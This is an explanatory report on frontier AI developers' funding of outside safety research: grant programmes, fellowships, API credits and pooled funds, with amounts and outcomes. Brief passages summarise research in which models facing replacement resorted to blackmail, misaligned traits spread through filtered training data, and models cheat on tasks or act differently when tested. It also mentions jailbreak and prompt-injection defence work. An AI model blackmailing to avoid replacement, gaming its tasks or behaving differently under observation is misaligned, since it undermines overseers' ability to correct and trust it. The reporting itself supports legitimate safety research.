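# How frontier AI developers fund safety research outside their own walls

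## What developers give outside researchers, and why

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies employ people to study the risks of their own models, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended (the problem researchers call alignment), and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. They also support external safety research, which is the same kind of work done by people they do not employ, mostly in universities, nonprofits and small specialist firms. Internal safety capacity is the staff, computing power, access and authority that a developer devotes to safety work inside the company.

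That definition should include authority because an outsider can find a fault in a model and still have no power to hold back its release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that researchers on company fellowships typically have an advisory role and no direct say over products.

### The channels

Developers' support reaches outside researchers in the seven main ways named in the table. API credits give researchers a limited amount of free use of a developer's models through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Equity-derived giving means donations funded by shares in an AI developer, whoever holds them.

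| Channel | Who chooses the recipient | What the recipient gets | What the giver can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant | Company staff, from applications | Cash, sometimes with model access and technical help | Any follow-on grant; under many contracts, unspent money too |
| Fellowship | Company staff | A stipend, computing power and a mentor for some months | Support beyond the end date |
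| API credits | Company staff, who check fit with the programme's priorities | Free use of models that are already public | The account, if the company finds a breach of its rules; credits left unused at expiry |
| Deeper model access | Company staff | Unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, or internal records | The access itself, sometimes without notice |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Cash, sometimes with computing power | A donor's next contribution to the fund |
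| Paid evaluation | Company staff | A fee or credits, plus access to the model under test | Access, later contracts and, in some contracts, permission to publish |
| Equity-derived giving | Whoever controls the shares or the fund that holds them | Shares, or money from their sale | Donations not yet made |

Programmes often combine several kinds of support. When Anthropic announced $5 million in August 2026 for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, it offered cash, model access and technical support. For the fellowship groups starting in May and July 2026, it advertised $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from its research staff. Fellows work mainly with public models and open-source tools. The fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April also provides a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to internal systems. Its fellows may therefore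 see little more of the company's models than customers do, even if they know its researchers well. Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for outside work, often under broader labels such as responsible AI.

Pooled funds differ in how independent their administrators are from the donors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments and charities. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, but the Forum has managed it since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are also donors to the fund.

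Giving from equity is the hardest channel to measure, because much of it has been promised but not yet given. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In October 2026 the company said it would also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which The Business Journal's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. Stockholders still had to approve the plan, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The company suggested using the fund for large donations to established nonprofits and payments to particular populations. It is not yet clear whether any of this money will go to safety research.

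### Gifts, contracts and credits

Companies usually fund university research through either a gift or a sponsored research agreement. A gift gives the company no contractual claim to results, review or intellectual property. A sponsored research agreement is a contract that pays for a defined project and sets rights over results, publication and confidential information. A company may call either one a "grant" in a press release.

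The line between a gift and other funding is fairly exact. *Contract Accord 11* (2019), guidance from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies, lists conditions that conflict with treating money as a gift, including a detailed budget or statement of work, progress reports, company review of draft publications, preferred access to results, protection of the company's confidential information, and the return of unspent funds. A donor may still name the field, the laboratory or even the professor it wants to support, and may ask for an annual report of spending. UIDP observes that gifts are usually a small fraction of a company's funding to a university, since companies tend to want something in return.

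A developer gets more rights from a sponsored research agreement than from a gift. The University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO* compares the two. The university owns the results in both cases. A donor receives an acknowledgement and a short report, while a sponsor receives detailed technical and financial reports and an option to license the results. At the University of Michigan, a sponsor typically has 45 days after hearing of an invention to take up such an option, then up to three months to negotiate. Oregon keeps full publication rights under both arrangements, though a sponsor may ask for advance copies. Sponsors elsewhere usually obtain a right to review manuscripts before publication, according to guidance from the National Academies Press, which also says that university researchers must be able to publish.

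Cost also affects the choice between a gift and a sponsored project. Oregon charges overhead, which pays for buildings and administration, on sponsored projects but not on gifts. Professors sometimes encourage companies to make gifts because this gives the professors more freedom in how they spend the money. UIDP warns companies against using gifts to avoid overhead.

Credits pay only for the developer's own models, whereas cash can also pay a doctoral student, buy hardware or rent a competitor's model. OpenAI caps credits at $1,000 per application, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. They expire after 12 months, and OpenAI will not move them to a new university if the researcher changes jobs. The dollar figure is based on the developer's price list, which may not match what the use costs the developer to supply. A grant of $1,000 in credits can therefore differ from $1,000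 in cash in both its value to the researcher and its cost to the developer.

Even free access can stall after the award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI access or computing power, most of them for science in general. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda then followed one award, a workspace with 25 seats, at a US university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, and Lavinda was the applicant, but it shows that a count of awards can overstate how much research they made possible.

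### One project, from call to publication

Suppose a computer scientist and two doctoral students want to find out whether AI models leave relevant steps out of their written reasoning when they identify a prompt as a likely test. The group has no money for the project, so it asks a developer for funding. The developer can influence such a project at five points: topic, selection, access, review and renewal.

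The developer can influence the group's choice of topic before the group has written anything, because it has already published a request for proposals naming what it wants studied. OpenAI's call for credit applications lists seven areas, including alignment, misuse and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), though the company also welcomes questions it has not thought of. The imagined project fits easily within the list, but a study of the company's lobbying would not. The influence of such a list is clearest in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out five priorities for $200 million and tells applicants that projects within them are more likely to win money, though it invites others. Guidance can also cover method. Anthropic promised that recipients of its wellbeing grants would work fully independently, but it also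 published its view of what makes an evaluation rigorous. For instance, clinical experts should help design it, and it should penalise a model for refusing too much as well as for complying too readily. This is sensible advice, and applicants who want the money will probably follow it.

Who selects the projects depends on the programme. OpenAI staff review applications for the company's credits in four rounds a year, judging whether each proposal suits the programme's research priorities. The UK institute runs the competition for the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave that fund $7.5 million and states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets more of the already vetted projects go ahead. A donor in that position still chooses which fund to support but no longer chooses the projects.

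Access matters more to this group than cash, since hidden reasoning is hard to study from the outside. Credits cover only public models. To study unreleased ones, the group could have applied under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which opened them to safety researchers. The terms let OpenAI review prompts and answers for enforcement and stop access without prior notice. They also barred researchers from using outputs to train another model, which would rule out training a small imitation to study how it works. Researchers with ordinary accounts risk suspension, because safety tests that provoke bad behaviour can resemble misuse. OpenAI directs those who think it suspended them in error to an appeals form.

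*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. More of each would make tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but developers have reasons for caution. Providing more takes up staff time and could, in unlikely cases, lead to leaks of proprietary information.

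A company that funds research through a gift has no right to see the paper, while one with a sponsored agreement will probably read the manuscript before publication. The strictest review terms appear in the contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which apply to firms and nonprofits that assess models before release. They must submit work for written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published after going through it. Still, a right to approve publication is much stronger than the advance copy that Oregon allows its sponsors.

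When the support runs out, the students may be only halfway through their degrees. A researcher who wants more OpenAI credits files a new application and describes the progress so far. The findings can matter at this stage even if nobody at the company mentions them, because the group knows who will read its next proposal and may have known it while writing up the last results. This kind of influence would not appear in any contract.

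### Stated and suspected motives

Developers most often explain their outside funding as a way to widen the range of ideas. In explaining its Alignment Project grant, OpenAI argued that companies are well placed for work that needs the newest models and large amounts of computing, but that in many other kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Theoretical work that fits no company's plans would matter most if today's safety methods stop working as models grow more capable, which nobody can rule out.

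Developers say they support evaluations and give early access so that outsiders can check their work. OpenAI says independent assessment protects against "self-confirmation", the danger that a team finds what it expects in its own model. It offers all its third-party assessors a fee or credits, which never depend on the result, though some decline because of their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outsiders bring independent methods and sometimes specialised or classified knowledge that a developer lacks, while internal teams know the systems better. It says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them.

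Fellowships are also meant to bring new people into safety research. When Anthropic set up its programme, at first for 10 to 15 people over six months, it said that supporting newcomers had sped up progress on its own safety priorities and would enlarge the pool of researchers in the field.

Critics suspect other motives, including reputation and recruitment. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicised its fellowship hours after The New Yorker revealed that the company had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI must have planned the programme before that day, though companies also tend to know when a long investigation is about to appear. Safety researchers are also scarce, and Campus Technology describes companies competing for them with pay and computing power. A fellowship lets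 a developer watch a potential recruit work for several months and gives the fellow a reason to think well of the company.

The most far-reaching suspicion is that funding shapes the debate about the companies themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) starts from an unusual feature of the field: the industry pays for much of the research and controls the data it needs, and regulators might use that research to restrain the industry. Experts in AI safety and ethics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) raised concerns about the influence of commercially motivated companies on research, and about the rigour and neutrality of what companies produce. A policy manager at a nonprofit had acted on these concerns by paying for student fellowships at universities.

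## OpenAI's grant programmes since 2023 and what came of them

Since 2023, OpenAI has promised about $20 million through six grant programmes for outside work on AI's safety, security, governance or effects on society. Half of that was for the Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023, the only programme of the six devoted mainly to the risks of advanced AI. The mental health and teen programmes fund research on how AI affects users, and the policy grants fund work on the economy and society. The earliest programme funded work on how the public could help set rules for AI. The cybersecurity grants are mostly for using AI to defend ordinary computer systems, though a few projects examine weaknesses in the models themselves. The total excludes a $50 million fund that OpenAI promised in July 2025. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the fund's first grants went to more than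 200 nonprofits, few of them dedicated to technology, to spend as they chose.

OpenAI's promises are much easier to establish than its payments. In the table, "not disclosed" means that OpenAI did not give the information in its announcements about the programme.

| Programme | Promised | Recipients named | Money known to be paid | Published results | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic inputs, May 2023 | $1 million (ten grants of $100,000) | All ten teams | OpenAI reports making all ten awards | Code and a summary of findings, January 2024 | None known; OpenAI formed an internal team |
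| Cybersecurity, 2023 | $1 million in cash, credits or equivalents | Eight, of 28 funded by March 2025 | Not disclosed | Project summaries; some public tools | Open continuously; wider call in March 2025, change of focus in February 2026 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | 13 organisations, in a tax return | $4.93 million in 2024 | At least one paper credits a grant | None known |
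| Mental health, December 2025 | Up to $2 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI was considering an expansion in January 2026 |
| Policy, August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Several of the 14 projects' hosts | Not disclosed | None known yet | None known |
| Teen development, September 2026 | $5 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | First updates due in early 2027 | Too early |

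### Public input and cyber defence

In May 2023 OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, then called OpenAI, Inc., offered ten grants of $100,000 each. The call, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), asked for experiments in how a democratic process could decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The nonprofit received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners.

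Eight months later, OpenAI published code from the projects and *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which describes what the teams had learned. Some of the findings pointed to problems with using a survey to decide how a model should behave. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that this optimism was associated with support for the way models behave, so a developer that relied on such volunteers would overestimate public support. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's Whisper, handled those languages poorly.

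Other teams worked on how to combine people's views. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines for AI models that won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them. The Generative Social Choice team used mathematical theory to select a few positions that together represent the range of opinion. Inclusive.AI let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt.

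OpenAI said it was forming a Collective Alignment team of its own researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and feeding it into its models, and to run pilots with the grantees. It did not announce another round of these grants. The account contains no example of a grantee's method changing how a model behaves, though in January 2024 it was probably too early for one.

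The cybersecurity programme also began in 2023. OpenAI set aside $1 million, to be awarded in increments of $10,000 as cash, API credits or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical tools for defence and would not consider offensive projects. OpenAI's terms limit each grant to the approved project, and recipients cannot sell credits or exchange them for cash.

By June 2024 more than 600 people or groups had applied, and OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the projects it had supported. Two of them bear directly on the security of AI models. A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and researchers at Dartmouth were trying to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training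 data by querying it. Most of the other projects used models to defend something else. A Boston University group wanted to use them to find and repair faults in code, and the company Coguard used AI to catch badly configured software. The ban on offensive work evidently allowed simulated attacks, since a group at MIT was studying how to automate them.

Some recipients had already produced work others could use. Mithril Security had released code and a white paper on running models so that even an administrator cannot see users' data. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual grantee, had made free tools and training for journalists, students and investigators. The update describes research still in progress at the university laboratories.

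The programme kept going longer than any of the other five. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI reported 28 funded projects from over a thousand applications. It also invited proposals on a wider range of subjects, including the security of AI agents, and added "microgrants" consisting only of API credits. If the 28 projects shared the original $1 million, the average award was under $36,000, but OpenAI may have enlarged the fund, and it does not disclose the split between cash and credits. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, an entry on a funding-listings website, reproduces a notice of 5 February 2026 in which OpenAI announced a new focus on deploying its models at large scale. That sounds closer to distributing a product to defenders than to funding research, although a third party's copy of a notice is weak evidence of how the programme now works.

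### The Superalignment Fast Grants

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people safe and under control, and for its project to solve it. The company argued that the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, might no longer be enough for such systems. In that method, people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

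OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million through *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on aligning superhuman AI systems. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field.

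In the call, OpenAI named three directions of particular interest. One was weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn to behave well from a weaker supervisor, as a superhuman system would have to learn from people. Another was interpretability, which might, for instance, produce a lie detector for a model. The third was scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people check the work of other AI. OpenAI also welcomed proposals on honesty, resistance to attack, tests of models, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. All of this is external safety research in the strict sense, and much of it was close to what OpenAI's own team was studying.

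OpenAI asked grantees for just a short email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay the students' computing money directly to them, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it. It also planned to put all the winners in a shared online workspace with OpenAI researchers and to hold office hours. The fellowship was for one year "in the first instance", and OpenAI hoped to continue it if it went well.

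### Where the $10 million went

OpenAI's own pages contain little information about the outcome. The application page for OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the deadline, 18 February 2024, but does not list the winners. Most of what is known comes from the tax return that OpenAI's nonprofit had to file for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. It lists every US organisation to which the nonprofit gave more than $5,000 that year. Fourteen of the payments, to 13 organisations, are labelled "Superalignment Research Grant".

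| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
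| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

All the recipients are universities or research institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. No payment came near the $2 million maximum, although a payment could be an instalment of a larger award or cover several professors at the same university. The payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania are exactly the size of a student fellowship, so they may be fellowships that OpenAI paid through the universities after all. The return does not name the researchers or describe their projects.

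These grants made up about two thirds of what the nonprofit gave away in 2024. The nonprofit also paid $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, the industry's pooled fund. Neither payment is labelled a Fast Grant.

That leaves about $5.1 million of the promised $10 million unaccounted for. The return reports no grants to individuals or foreign organisations, so any fellowships paid directly to students, or awards to universities outside the United States, must have come from another source or in another year. Schmidt may have paid some winners himself, OpenAI's company may have paid others, and some grants may have run into 2025. OpenAI may also never have awarded the full sum. It is unclear from the public record which of these explanations is right, and the gap does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

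It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's. One commenter on Yadav's post about the grants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, said that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme. The comment is weak evidence because it cites no source, but it is consistent with the tax return, which shows that the nonprofit received $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024. The return does not name the donor. If it was Schmidt, his money would have been enough to cover every Fast Grants payment that can be traced, and OpenAI's own contribution would have to be in the untraced half of the programme.

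### After the team was dissolved

OpenAI had promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, by the middle of March 2024. Two months later, the team behind the programme no longer existed. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in the same week in May, when about 25 people remained on the team. The call for applications lists both men among its contributors.

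At least 13 organisations received grant money during 2024, and most of the winners had probably heard of their awards before OpenAI dissolved the team in May. The tax return gives only totals for the calendar year, so OpenAI could have made every payment before the dissolution or made some of them months afterwards. The return also doesn't show whether any winner lost a later instalment.

Grantees may have missed out on the conversations OpenAI had offered them with its alignment researchers, because several of the people best placed to hold them had left. The nonprofit that made the payments could hardly have provided them instead, since its only employee in 2024 was its treasurer and secretary, Chris Clark, who worked for it about ten hours a week. Clark had helped with the call, so the programme still had an administrator who knew it, but it is unclear who read the quarterly emails or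 whether the office hours took place.

Acknowledgements in papers offer another way to trace the grants. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published in July 2024, an author listed as RS acknowledges an "OpenAI Superalignment grant" along with support from Stanford Data Science. This matches the payment to Stanford and shows that at least one grantee was publishing after the team ended. The paper itself is harder to credit to the grant, because it surveys technical problems in governing AI, which was not among the directions named in the call, and its many authors also thank Open Philanthropy, Google, the US National Science Foundation and others. RS may have used the OpenAI money mainly for something else.

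With 13 institutions funded, other papers very probably acknowledge the grants too. Finding them means searching acknowledgements one at a time, because OpenAI has published no list of results like the one it produced for the democratic inputs teams, whose programme cost a tenth as much. The tax return summarises the nonprofit's alignment grants in part of one sentence, in a statement of accomplishments that also covers the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini model. OpenAI required grantees to make their findings public, but readers have no practical way to find out what the $10 million produced.

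OpenAI is not known to have run a second round of the Fast Grants or continued the student fellowship, and it has not explained why. The departure of the people who designed the programme is a more plausible reason than a shortage of money, which is unlikely because the nonprofit still had $14.1 million in cash at the end of 2024.

### Mental health

OpenAI returned to funding alignment research outside the company through other arrangements. It gave money to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and its new Safety Fellowship was due to run from September 2026 to February 2027. The three later programmes in the table are about users, the economy and policy.

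On 1 December 2025, OpenAI published *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, which offered up to $2 million in total and gave researchers 18 days to apply. The company said that people would increasingly use AI in personal areas of their lives and that research on the consequences was still at an early stage across the industry. It said that supporting independent researchers would "spark new ideas, deepen understanding, and accelerate innovation across the ecosystem".

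At the time, OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over this subject. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or had created harmful delusions in people with no history of mental illness. The lawsuits may not have prompted the call, since OpenAI had already been changing how its models respond to people in distress and had published research on emotional use of ChatGPT. Still, a company facing such lawsuits has reasons to want better evidence and to be seen looking for it, and a grant programme serves both purposes.

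OpenAI wanted the projects it funded to produce datasets, tests or scoring guides, or findings that its safety staff could act on. One of its examples was research into the slang people use to talk about mental health, which the software that screens conversations may miss. A study like that could make ChatGPT safer fairly quickly, but it would be less help to someone who wanted to know how often chatbots harm their users. The call was broad enough to allow research on that question too.

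A panel of OpenAI's researchers and experts reviewed more than 1,000 entries. In an update on 28 January 2026, the company said that it had told the winners and was looking for ways to expand the work. It did not name the winners in the update, or say how many awards it had made or how much of the $2 million it had committed. The names matter because research on whether chatbots contribute to delusions or suicide could be used as evidence in court.

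### Policy and teenagers

The policy grants of August 2026 are smaller, and more of the recipients are known. OpenAI had asked for proposals earlier that year in a long policy document. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that 14 projects would share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Credits therefore make up as much as half of the grants' stated value.

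The recipients span the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly study how AI disrupts American workers. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits attached to the person, for an economy changed by AI. Chalfant also names the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and mentions organisations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. OpenAI describes the aim as economic opportunity and "societal resilience". The projects described so far are about jobs and benefits, though resilience could also include some severe risks, especially at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear weapons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, spoke for the programme.

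The teen development programme, announced on 8 September 2026, is the second largest of the six, after the Fast Grants. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with awards of up to $1 million. The topics include emotional wellbeing, friendships and family life, differences between groups of teenagers, and whether safeguards work. Applicants who plan to study minors must explain how they will obtain consent, protect privacy and respond if a participant reveals that they are in danger. Recipients can spend no more than 10% of a grant on overhead.

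When selecting proposals, OpenAI looks for projects that can produce trustworthy findings whether or not these favour AI companies, and it asks applicants to disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest. But it also scores proposals on how well they complement its internal research agenda and may give preference to studies involving ChatGPT. That preference is reasonable, since a study of the product teenagers use will probably be more informative than one of a laboratory substitute. However, it also means that OpenAI's staff and advisers will choose who studies the company's own product.

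Grantees must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report later. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it, whereas it expected every Fast Grants recipient to release results. Under the terms in the call, a researcher who finds that ChatGPT harms some teenagers is free to publish, though winners may also have to sign a grant agreement. If the researcher decides not to publish, the findings will reach OpenAI but not the public.

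The company planned to notify the winners by 13 November 2026. The money comes from OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that also issued the mental health call. For-profit companies do not file the public return that made the Fast Grants payments traceable. Unless OpenAI publishes the recipients' names and the amounts for these programmes, outsiders will have to rely on what the recipients choose to disclose.

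## Fellowships and the path into the companies

A developer's fellowship pays someone to do research for a few months, guided by the company's researchers. Fellows work much more closely with the company than most grantees do. OpenAI asked its Superalignment grantees for a short email every quarter, whereas a fellow at Anthropic meets a company mentor every week and usually works on a project that began as the mentor's idea.

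The Anthropic Fellows Program has a much longer record than OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

### From application to paper

Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research and has a research centre in Berkeley, California, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's programme. It also runs the workspace where many of the fellows sit. According to a January 2026 advertisement from Anthropic, candidates submit an application with references, then complete technical assessments and interviews, and finally have a discussion about research. They must program fluently in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and some successful fellows came from physics or mathematics.

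Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to the new fellows, who each choose one and develop it with a mentor. The projects have to fit the company's research priorities, so fellows choose within a range of topics Anthropic has already set. Potential mentors include Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's superalignment team.

Fellows work on their projects 40 hours a week. When Anthropic launched the programme, it wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The goal is now a public output, such as a paper. The original goal was more useful to the fellow, because a first-authored paper helps when applying to any employer. At the end, Anthropic may extend the fellowship or offer the fellow a job.

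Anthropic does not employ its fellows, so their work counts as external safety research. In practice, though, a fellow is more like a temporary member of a company team than a university grantee, because company staff propose the subject, supervise the work and may be deciding whether to hire the fellow.

### What the fellows have produced

Some of the fellows' work is useful well beyond Anthropic. One group studied "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained another model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data, though only when the two models shared a base model. The result matters to any developer that trains new models on the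 output of older ones.

Another group released open-source tools that partly reveal the steps a model takes internally to reach an answer. Researchers elsewhere can use them to change a feature inside a supported model and see how the output changes. A third project put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over their goals, some resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

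Anthropic has also used fellows' research in its own products. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of ASL-3, the stricter protections it applies to its more dangerous models.

Anthropic says that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and, more recently, that over 65% of fellows across the whole programme have published work from their fellowship. The difference is weak evidence of a decline, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. The first cohort was also planned to have only 10 to 15 members, so a couple of people could have moved its rate by more than ten percentage points. The newer figure amounts to more than 130 people, many of whom will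 have shared a paper. Neither figure measures the quality of the research.

### What one fellow costs

Anthropic has shortened the fellowship since its launch and made it much more generous. The totals below assume that a fellow stays for the standard period and spends the whole research budget.

| | First cohort, March 2025 | Cohorts of May and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months (26 weeks) | Four months (about 17.3 weeks) |
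| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Stipend in total | $54,600 | $66,700 |
| Research budget per month | About $10,000 | About $15,000, for computing |
| Research budget in total | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| **Cost of one fellow** | **About $115,000** | **About $127,000** |
| Cost per month | About $19,000 | About $32,000 |

The total cost of one fellow has therefore risen by only about a tenth, but Anthropic gets two months less work for it, so the cost per month has risen by about two thirds. The actual increase may be larger, because the original $10,000 also had to cover data collected from people and other research expenses, which Anthropic now appears to fund separately.

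These totals leave out benefits and the mentors' time. Anthropic's new Residency, a similar programme for senior people, pays up to the equivalent of $500,000 a year. If a mentor's time is worth that much and each fellow takes up five hours of it a week, mentoring adds about $21,000 per fellow. But the computing may cost Anthropic less than $60,000, since it receives whatever fellows spend on its own models as revenue.

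Two hundred fellows at $115,000 to $127,000 each would cost about $23 million to $25 million. The estimate is rough because some fellows have not finished and others will have spent less than their full budget. Even so, the total is probably more than the roughly $20 million that OpenAI has promised through its six grant programmes since 2023.

Anthropic's stipend for fellows is high by academic standards. A fellow gets almost as much in four months as the $75,000 that OpenAI's Fast Grants offered student fellows as a stipend for a year. The amount may still be rising. Anthropic advertised $4,615 a week, or about $80,000 over four months, for the economics and policy fellows due to start in January 2027, but it is unclear whether safety fellows will receive the same.

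### The newer tracks

In March 2026, Anthropic was still advertising the programme as a way to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". By June it had widened, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) described five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics, society and policy. In its advertisement for the January 2027 economics and policy fellows, Anthropic gave the programme's purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of safety.

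The safety track still funds safety research, and so does much of the security track. In one security project, fellows built AI agents that found exploitable flaws worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. This is useful evidence of what criminals could soon do with the same models.

The other tracks are harder to classify. The systems track's full name, "ML Systems & Performance", suggests engineering to make models faster or cheaper to train and run. Developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards for its behaviour, both to make models more capable and to make them behave well. A project in that track could therefore be safety research, such as studying why models learn to cheat on their tasks, or capability work, such as teaching them to write better code. The economics and policy fellows study AI's effects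 on society, which is mostly a different subject from the risks of the models themselves.

Anthropic does not disclose how many fellows are in each track, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the programme is still safety research. The safety track is older and may well be the largest. The hiring and publication rates probably describe mostly safety and security fellows, because the wider set of tracks seems to have been introduced only with the later 2026 cohorts.

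Anthropic also uses "fellow" for work meant mainly to improve its product. It advertises $100,000 to $167,000 for a four-month *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role, aimed at experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows will use internal tools to evaluate and improve the abilities of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in their own fields. Most of this money does not belong in a total of the company's support for outside safety research.

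### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is too new to judge. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so by early December its first fellows were just past the halfway point. OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July, but it is not known to have announced their number or names, and no results have appeared yet. The company did not state the stipend or computing budget in its announcement, so a calculation like the one for Anthropic is not possible.

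The two programmes are very similar in form. OpenAI also expects fellows to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models). They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and applicants send their questions to a Constellation address. Constellation, a nonprofit, therefore helps to run the entry route to two competing developers. But OpenAI's programme is somewhat broader than Anthropic's safety track. Its priorities include ethics and privacy, and it invites applications from social scientists.

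Google DeepMind is not known to run a safety fellowship of its own. Its academic fellowship programme supports early-career researchers in AI generally. One fellow will apply AI to genomics, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *New AI in genomics fellowship with the Sanger Institute and Google DeepMind*. The company has funded outside safety research in other ways, such as the joint call for proposals, worth up to $10 million, described in its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

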